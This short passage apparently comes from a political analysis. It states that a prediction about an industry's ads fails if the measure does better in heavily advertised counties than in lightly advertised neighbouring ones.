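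The prediction about the ads fails if the measure does better in counties where the industry advertised heavily than in neighbouring counties where it advertised little.
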